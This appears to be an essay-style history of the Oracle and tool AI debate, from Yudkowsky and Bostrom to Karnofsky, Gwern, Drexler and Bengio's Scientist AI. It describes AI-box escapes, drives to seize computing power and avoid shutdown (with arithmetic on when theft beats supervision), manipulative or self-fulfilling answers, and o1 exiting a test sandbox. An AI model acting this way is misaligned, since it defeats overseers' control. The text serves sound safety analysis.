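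Some researchers were interested in oracles mainly because they thought time was short. One of them, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute under Bostrom, wrote in *What are your most important disagreements with other FHI/SIAI people?* that Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time. He therefore wanted to explore several alternatives, including an oracle that might later help people build a Friendly AI.

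### Whether a machine needs goals to answer questions

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked whether a machine at or above the human level would act helpfully or harmfully, and tried to describe a goal structure that would make it benevolent. In 2002 he played a confined AI in two typed role-plays. Both times the person playing the guard agreed to let the AI out, but Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations.

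His approach is much more demanding than Bostrom's, as a later exchange on SL4 illustrates. Tim Freeman's *UCaRtMaAI paper* (2007) described an AI that would infer people's goals from their past behaviour and then serve them. If someone said "please get an apple for me", it would look for the simplest explanation of what that person wanted. It would also estimate how satisfied each person would be on a scale from 0 to 1023, and average the estimates to decide whom to help. Freeman defended comparing people's desires in this way by pointing out that most people would agree that his desire to stay alive tomorrow outweighs someone else's desire to eat dinner. An oracle would have to compare one person's wishes with another's only if somebody asked it to.

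Yudkowsky used the term "Oracle AI" in a 2007 email replying to Freeman, and some of his readers later took that as evidence that the term had always meant a machine with the goal of answering questions. In his 2008 blog post *Dreams of Friendliness*, he wrote that people who reinvent the Oracle AI usually begin by saying that a machine that just answers questions wouldn't need any goals. He replied that it would need goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick an answer out of all the possible responses.

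Suppose a chemist asks which of 10,000 compounds would best block a certain enzyme. Simulating one compound takes a minute, so simulating all of them would take about a week. A program that has to answer within an hour can run only sixty simulations and has to choose which compounds to test. It might try a few with very different shapes and then others that resemble the best of those. This choice largely determines how good the answer is, so Yudkowsky was right that answering a hard question involves more than looking something up.

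However, to choose among simulations, the program needs a way to tell which will be most informative, but it doesn't need any preference about what happens to the chemist or to itself. Green's theorem prover also had to select which facts to combine, and it had no aims beyond the proof. Yudkowsky's argument shows that an oracle must steer its own calculations, but not that it must want the world to be one way rather than another.

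That distinction is harder to maintain if simulations aren't enough. If the program also orders laboratory tests, it is choosing what people will do there. And if nobody limits the tests it can order, the most informative one may be dangerous.

Yudkowsky also mentioned a crude failure in which a machine fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions that it can answer quickly and with little computation. Such a machine tries to increase the number of questions it answers well, which is a goal about the world. The chemist's program has no such goal and only ranks the compounds it is given.

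Readers of the post discussed what would happen if a competitor built machines that act. One predicted that the oracle's owners would soon face a huge army of someone else's robots, and that their own AI would be screaming for release as the only way to prevent this. Another objected that an oracle wouldn't care. A more worrying suggestion was that, if the owners asked how to avoid defeat, the oracle might tell them to run 300,000 lines of code for a new AI that acts. A programmer reading one line every ten seconds would need about five months of working days to check it, and the owners would be in a hurry. They would end up running an agent that nobody had checked, even though the oracle had told the truth and hadn't tried to achieve anything.

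### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro gave a more general reason to worry about a machine with goals. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that such a machine will have unless its designers deliberately counteract it. His argument, which Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, starts from the economic idea that others can exploit a system that breaks certain rules of rational choice. For example, a program that prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to Madrid and Madrid to Paris will keep paying for tickets from one city to the next. A system that understood this would modify itself to make its choices more consistent.

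Omohundro then argued that having more resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. Without further precautions, an efficient goal-seeking system would therefore tend to copy itself, break into other computers and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety.

This applies to an oracle if its goal is to give correct answers. Suppose it scores 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that more computing power would raise its chance of being right from 0.90 to 0.99:

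```
Present computer:       0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90
More computing power:   0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
```

The extra computing power is worth 0.09 points a question, or 90 more correct answers in every thousand. If getting it loses the system fewer points than that, the system scores higher overall, and the score does not depend on whether it buys the computers or steals them.

Suppose people will switch the system off if they catch it stealing, which leaves it with a score of 0. If *p* is its chance of success, stealing gives an expected score of 0.99*p*, which is better than 0.90 only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Close supervision could therefore deter this system. But if getting caught only sends it back to its old computer, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

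Bostrom's five-second limit would also help, because a system can't acquire much hardware in five seconds. It would help less if the system's goal included its score on tomorrow's questions, since it could then use today's answer to persuade its owners to buy a larger computer. The designers would have to limit its goal to the current question.

There is a simpler reply, which is that none of this applies to a program that doesn't choose its actions by their effect on the score. Compare two programs:

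```
Program A:   for each possible answer:
                 estimate the chance that it is correct
             print the answer with the highest chance

Program B:   for each possible action:
                 estimate the chance that it leads to a correct answer
             carry out the action with the highest chance
```

Both programs would give better answers on a larger computer. Program B's possible actions include "take over another computer," which may rank highest. Program A compares only answers, so it cannot choose that action and will not try to get more computing power, though people may decide to give it some.

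Omohundro's argument about Program B is strong, but it has little to do with Program A. *Neutral AI*, an online essay on whether a program like Lenat's Cyc could have no goals, asks the relevant questions: can people stop an AI from taking more resources than a question deserves, and from deciding to make itself more intelligent as a step towards the answer? They can if the program chooses only among answers, or among a fixed set of calculations like the chemist's simulations. It is much harder if programmers let the program write and run new code on a network, because it can then choose almost any calculation a computer can do.

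### Chalmers and the sealed world

David Chalmers considered a stricter form of confinement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Much of the paper restates Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. According to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, this restatement includes the condition that nothing such as a nuclear war or a large asteroid intervenes.

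Chalmers discussed building such AI inside a simulated world, where its actions could not directly affect anything outside. But people want to learn something from it, and talking with it ends its isolation by giving it both information about people and a way to influence them. An oracle gets such information from the question itself. Someone who asks how to cure malaria has told it that there is an outside world, that people there get malaria, and that they can't cure it themselves.

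People could watch the simulated world without asking any questions. Suppose engineers in the simulation invent a better battery, and people outside copy the design. The battery may work if the simulation has the same chemistry as the real world, but then the engineers have learned a great deal about the real world. If the chemistry is different, the engineers know much less about people, but the battery is probably useless.

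A sealed world would still be useful as a test, because designers could see how a machine behaves before they talk to it. The test is weaker for a very intelligent machine, which might suspect that it is in a simulation and behave well until someone lets it out. Bostrom's oracle, by contrast, answers people's questions from the first day and relies on its goal for safety, rather than on ignorance of the outside world.

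### Three machines with one name

By 2010, "Oracle AI" could refer to three different kinds of machine. Suppose a hospital asks each one which drug works best against a new infection.

One kind of oracle is a confined agent, which has its own goal and answers questions because people have left it nothing else to do. If its goal is to make park benches, like the AI in Bostrom's example, it may recommend an excellent drug so that the hospital will trust it, or a drug that people can make only if they connect the AI to a factory. Vinge's objection to confinement was about this kind of machine.

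Another is a system whose goal is to answer correctly. That goal doesn't involve benches and gives it no reason to name the wrong drug, but more computing power would help it answer more accurately, as Omohundro's argument implies. The collaborative wiki entry *Oracle AI* also describes a "True Oracular AI" of this kind and notes that its designers would still have to specify human values. Which drug is best, for instance, depends on how much pain a patient would accept for a faster recovery.

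The last is a program with no goal about the world. It predicts the effect of each drug, prints the list in order and stops. It can still be badly wrong if its data are poor or if the doctor forgets to ask about side effects, but it has no goal that deceiving anyone would serve. By 2011 Karnofsky was using the term for a machine of roughly this kind.

All three machines might print the same page, so the hospital could not tell from the answer which one it had. Wilson's objection applies to all of them, because a doctor who follows a harmful plan does the same damage whichever machine produced it. The objections about escape and acquiring resources apply only to machines that choose actions to achieve a goal. People who used the same word for all three could easily end up refuting a proposal that nobody had made. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who treated confinement and Oracle AI as separate proposals,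 counted both among the most promising for the medium term.

It may also be hard for programmers to know which machine they have built. In the 1998 discussion, a participant called Samael said an AI would not want anything unless someone gave it a goal or it gained one through sloppy programming. Brown replied that Yudkowsky's AI could create its own goals from its understanding of the world. Yudkowsky had already asked Brown how anyone could be sure that the machine followed the goals they programmed. Program A is short enough for a reader to see that it only compares answers. Nobody could check a program large enough to answer the hospital's question just by reading it, so a designer who meant to build the last kind of machine might have built one of the others.

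## The 2012 dispute over tool AI, and the proposal since then

The people who argued about oracles on mailing lists mostly agreed that superhuman machines were coming, but Karnofsky came to the subject as a charity evaluator. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, and in May 2012 Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend it. One of his reasons was that the Institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. Yudkowsky's claim about McCarthy, Minsky and the others comes from the reply he published a month later.

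### Karnofsky's complaint

The Institute hoped to work out a theory of Friendly AI before anyone built a superhuman machine. Karnofsky thought a machine designed to be friendly would still be extremely dangerous. Even if the Institute had a formal argument for the machine's friendliness, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail unless people can try them out and correct them, and nobody could try out a machine that would start reshaping the world as soon as it was running.

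A tool would give people that opportunity, because they could read each plan, test part of it and change the question. Karnofsky also thought a tool might be so helpful in designing a Friendly AI that it would make all the earlier theory irrelevant.

He complained that the Institute had published almost nothing on why a general AI would have to be an agent. Its supporters often referred him to Omohundro's paper on AI drives, but Omohundro had defined AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, a definition that excludes tools. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, read a draft of the complaint and conceded that the Institute had not answered the point about tools in clear writing.

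Some people had told Karnofsky that a race for power would push programmers to build agents anyway. He replied that a programmer greedy enough to release an untested agent would not slow down to apply a theory of friendliness either, so the remedy was security measures against such people. This argument works for a greedy programmer, but a careful one who feared a greedy rival might also hurry, and would welcome a theory that was already finished.

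### The program, line by line

In simplified form, the short program from the 2011 emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn looks like this:

```
1   score = a scoring rule built from the user's request
2   for each possible action:
3       outcome = predict(action, data)
4       value = score(outcome)
5       if value is the highest so far, remember this action
6   report the remembered action
```

Suppose a city has 40 road deaths a year and its council asks how to reduce them. Line 1 turns the request into a rule that gives higher scores for fewer deaths. Karnofsky assumed the program could understand a request about as well as a person can. Line 2 goes through a fixed list of actions, such as lowering the speed limit, building more crossings and banning all vehicles. Line 3 predicts 31, 28 and 0 deaths a year for these three actions. Lines 4 and 5 score the outcomes and keep the ban.

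Line 6 then breaks the ban into its parts and shows the program's predictions for different times and conditions. The council sees that ambulances would stop running and shops would run out of food. It adds a condition about deliveries and emergency services, runs the program again, and gets the crossings.

Karnofsky thought only line 3 required abilities that existing people and computers lacked. He pictured it predicting the way humans do, but on better hardware and with more data than anyone could read. Tallinn said line 3 was also the part that worried him, and later said it hid all the potential problems. A machine that had to predict the effects of any action might, for example, look for more computing power. Karnofsky answered that people can consider an action without performing it, and that a program could likewise calculate a prediction from its data without interfering in the world.

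A reader quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a web discussion of the complaint, found an ambiguity in the same line. The program could predict what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the program prints it. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will survive the week. If the program publishes "yes", the bank has a 98 per cent chance of surviving. If it publishes "no", customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing. A program that chose the forecast most likely to be correct would publish "no" and probably cause the bank to fail. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it ignore the effect of its own forecast, which would make some of its forecasts wrong.

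### Tallinn's loop

Tallinn's other objection was that someone could add a "master" program to the tool:

```
repeat:
    ask the tool for the best next action
    carry it out
    add the result to the data
```

In his example, the master keeps asking which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky thought this would probably work, but he was not sure that a program able only to send data could do as much as a healthy person with plenty of money.

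Karnofsky was more worried about the people who would use the tool. In the emails with Tallinn he called it "an enormously dangerous entity", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He thought the first reckless owner could ask it for superweapons and probably take over the world without letting it act on its own. He considered the tool safe only with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from others. He wrote much less about this danger in his 2012 essay.

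By June 2011 Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about likelihood. Tallinn thought Karnofsky's position required three things: that the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, that its calculations would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another sort of AI. He put the chance of all three at less than 10 per cent, and probably less than 1 per cent. He was right that such a list needs strong evidence for every item, since three independent conditions that are each 90 per cent likely will all hold only about 73 per cent of the time. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position. He thought it most likely that people using narrower AI would make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built a general AI.

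### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky began with line 2, because no program can check every possible action. A plan with 20 steps and ten choices at each step has 100 billion billion versions. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. Real route planners use shortcuts, and some of these guarantee only that the route will be within a known factor of the best. If the factor is 1.5 and the motorway takes 35 minutes, a planner could recommend the coast road, which takes 50. The plan the user gets therefore depends on which plans the search finds easily, as well as on the scoring rule.

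This is also true of Google Maps, which is harmless. Yudkowsky's argument matters for harder problems, such as his example of the Rubik's Cube. Researchers needed about thirty years to prove that some positions require 20 moves and to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. Nobody can find such solutions by ordinary thinking, so Karnofsky's fast copy of human prediction could not find them either. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to beat humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. Critics pointed out that theorem provers had found new results without doing either. But those programs work in one narrow field, and Karnofsky wanted a tool that could advise on anything.

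Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the answers. If someone asks a chess computer why a move is best, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people can't confirm by reasoning alone that the protein will fold into the right shape. They could make the protein and test it in a laboratory, though, which is how they check a human chemist's ideas. Testing is much harder for a plan that can be tried only once, such as a reform of the banking system.

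His most important argument was about line 6. A commenter had suggested a case in which a sick man asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program correctly reports that he will die soon whatever he does, and he despairs and kills himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost.

This can happen only if the program chooses its words by predicting what the reader will do. Another participant replied that an ordinary tool would choose the plan separately from the way of presenting it. Google Maps, for example, draws its route the same way regardless of how the driver feels about it. But a plan with a million steps is too long to print, so something has to select which parts the reader sees. A program instructed to give the reader accurate beliefs can do so by making those beliefs come true, and one instructed to produce a good result may do better by lying.

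Designers could avoid both problems with a fixed form that always lists the plan's cost, its expected deaths and the laws it would break, but the form would miss any harm nobody had thought to include. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen cites a similar warning from Stuart Armstrong that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that people had repeatedly built good displays for programs that do not think like people. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps was too simple to be a fair comparison. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to say why it made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of finding out. Later developments favour Yudkowsky on this point. The leading AI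 systems are now neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and researchers can explain only a small part of what these networks calculate.

Even so, Yudkowsky said that a tool might turn out to be the best design. But he said its builders would need the same specialists as the builders of a Friendly AI, to find out how the mathematics could go wrong. He therefore denied that choosing tools would make the Institute's work useless.

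### The historical claim

Yudkowsky used history to answer the charge of neglect, arguing that the Institute could not have published a reply to every proposal and that tool AI did not stand out among them. Besides the six men on his list, he named several contemporaries who favoured other proposals. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted people to merge with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that valued a certain kind of complexity.

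These examples show that experts disagreed, but the Institute's own proposal was no more popular. One critic answered that many more researchers had worked on tools than on Friendly AI, and named Winograd, Schank and Lenat. The critic's main point, which doesn't depend on these three examples, was that if a proposal's rarity were a reason to ignore it, the Institute would have had to ignore Friendly AI too. Yudkowsky's explanation of why the Institute had not discussed tools did not show that it should ignore them.

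Yudkowsky had also met the idea before, having answered Brown's proposal for a powerful tool in 1998. In 2008 he described what people usually say when they reinvent the Oracle AI. If newcomers reinvented it often enough for him to recognise the pattern, the idea was fairly obvious to them, even if it was not to McCarthy or Good. That makes the lack of a clear published answer harder to excuse.

Yudkowsky's other reason was that most software acts without human approval. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's permission. Factory robots move by themselves, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He said people notice the software that talks to them and forget the rest.

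This is a good reply to Karnofsky's statement that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. However, a fuel controller does one narrow job that engineers have tested for years. That fits what Karnofsky had told Tallinn, that people don't connect software to something that acts until they are very confident it is safe. Trading programs fit this less well. In August 2012, two months after Yudkowsky's reply, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

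Karnofsky had also suspected that so few AI experts worried about machines with the wrong goals because they assumed AI would be built as a tool. He later changed his mind after getting to know AI researchers and seeing how they received Bostrom's book, as he describes in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then helped to run, published the essay. His change of mind supports Yudkowsky's view that experts had not settled on tools as the answer, but it leaves open whether tools are safer than agents.

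### Bostrom's warning about search

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated tools as a category alongside oracles, genies and sovereigns. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* report his view that anyone who can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI. A machine that can answer any question in ordinary language has to understand people's words, and according to *Superintelligence* it could then probably also understand their intentions fairly well. In that case, the builders of an oracle would already have much of what they needed to build a genie that obeyed commands as people meant them.

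Bostrom's main worry about tools was that a powerful search can find solutions its users never imagined. He described an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits to produce a regular oscillation. The researchers had not given it a capacitor, a part that such circuits normally need. The program found a circuit that worked anyway, by acting as a radio and picking up signals from nearby computers. The program had only tried many arrangements in search of a higher score, and one of them used equipment outside the experiment.

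The researchers had time to study that circuit, and it harmed nobody. If a tool printed an equally strange plan for a power grid, people could study that too, but they may miss its equivalent of the radio. Bostrom also thought the search itself might do damage before it produced a plan to read. He suggested that a machine deliberately built as an agent, with its goals clearly separated from its beliefs, could be more predictable than a tool whose search had developed something like goals by accident.

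*Tools want to become agents* adds a simpler problem. If a user asks for the most efficient plan, the most capable resource available is usually the AI itself, so the best plan will tend to put it in charge. A charity that asks how to deliver mosquito nets cheaply might get a plan that begins by giving the AI control of the warehouses and lorries. The charity could rule out such plans in its question, but it would have to be willing to pay for more staff and deliver fewer nets.

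### Gwern's case for agents

Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) examined the disadvantages of keeping people involved. It relied partly on Amdahl's law, which describes how much a whole process speeds up when one step gets faster. Suppose a program takes one second to choose an action and a person takes nine seconds to approve it. Making the program instant would cut the total from ten seconds to nine, while removing the person would cut it to one. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay.

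Branwen also thought that users want results rather than advice. For example, people ask for directions because they want to arrive. He wrote that law and fear of rare disasters might slow the change from tools to agents, but that the pressure to change would always exist. RAND, an American research organisation, has since modelled the economics of the choice by comparing a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where machines work at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. These cases are deliberately extreme, and a country could choose something in between, such as allowing agents to book travel but forbidding them to copy themselves.

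He then argued that agents would also be more intelligent. An agent with enough data to learn when to stop acting can always match a tool, because it can choose only to answer, and it can do better whenever acting helps. Acting is especially helpful for learning. A researcher who chooses each experiment after seeing the last result can often reach the same conclusion with far fewer experiments than one who fixes them all in advance.

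Some of Branwen's examples don't count against Karnofsky's idea of a tool. Branwen treated a neural network's choice of which part of a picture to focus on, or how long to work on a question, as a kind of action, but a tool can make these choices and still only print an answer. His examples of machines that pick their own experiments are stronger, because those machines affect the world in order to learn.

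Others have argued that most of a machine's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed dataset, and that training it to act adds comparatively little. Language models were good evidence for this until about 2024. Since then developers have improved them greatly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Much of that training uses mathematics and programming problems, where the model produces only text, so the improvement supports Branwen's view of learning better than his view that tools must lose to agents.

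### Drexler's services

Drexler returned to the subject in *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he argued that people might get all the benefits of superhuman AI from a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One service might translate documents, another design chips, and another write programs for new services. Each would work for a set time with set resources and then deliver its result. AI could still improve rapidly, because the services would speed up research, but no single machine would have to pursue a long-term goal of its own.

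This resembles the technical AI of his 1986 book, with the important addition that the services could also talk to people. In 2019, *Book Review*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, presented the report to general readers and said that AI safety research had become harder to follow since Bostrom's book.

Drexler did not deny that agents could be dangerous. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying of these concerns, "their importance is assumed, not debated". The essay objects that people could probably turn well-behaved tools into badly behaved agents with little effort. It adds that this is hardly a reason to stop studying tools, since every other approach has the same problem.

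Drexler's forecast has been partly right. Companies sell AI as a service and usually give it one limited job at a time. But since 2020 a single language model has been able to translate, write programs and plan a journey, so the separate specialist machines he described have been less necessary than he expected.

### Scientist AI

The most developed recent version of the proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop neural networks. In February 2025 he and his colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. That June he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

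Scientist AI would have two parts. One would produce theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. The system would give each theory a probability, based on how simple it was and how well it fitted the data, and would combine the theories in its answers rather than settle on one.

The design also treats what people write as evidence to explain. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text, so it may repeat a false claim because people often make it. Scientist AI would instead record that a company had said its drug was safe, and would consider two possible explanations, that the drug was safe and that the company wanted to sell it. This addresses the problem that a tool might contain something like an agent. Branwen had thought this problem mostly theoretical until he saw how well the language model GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning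 only to predict text.

Bengio and his colleagues want to use the system in scientific research and also as a guard for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guard would estimate the chance of harm. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, while another has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20 per cent chance:

```
0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.0607
```

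The combined risk is about 6 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the guard blocks the action, even though the action is safe under the more likely theory. A more cautious guard would use the plausible theory that predicts the highest risk, which here is 20 per cent.

Several of the old objections apply to Scientist AI. Tallinn's loop would turn it into an agent too, so its owners would have to prevent anyone from adding such a loop. It would also be at a disadvantage in Branwen's competition, because considering many theories takes far more calculation than considering one. If none of the guard's theories includes the real danger, the sum above will be too low. Unlike a human supervisor, though, the guard could check an agent's actions at the agent's own speed. The 2025 paper was a plan for research and did not report a working system.

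### Agents in use

Meanwhile, AI companies have built agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says companies build agents because customers want them. Most of these agents work much as Tallinn described. A language model proposes an action, an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one.

Such models sometimes act in ways their developers did not plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions a test of o1, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2024. OpenAI asked o1 to break into a server set up for the test and find a hidden piece of text, but the server had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the server, and had it print the text.

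Karnofsky predicted in 2011 that people would not let powerful software act until they were very confident that it was safe. Companies sell agents that their own developers can't fully predict, which counts against his prediction. The o1 case is weaker evidence against it, because people become confident in software by testing it. The companies' commercial reasons for building agents fit Vinge's expectation that competition would favour machines with fewer restrictions. Karnofsky was right, however, that the same system can run as a tool or as an agent. A company that disconnects its model from other software still has a program that answers questions, but it loses the work the agent was doing.
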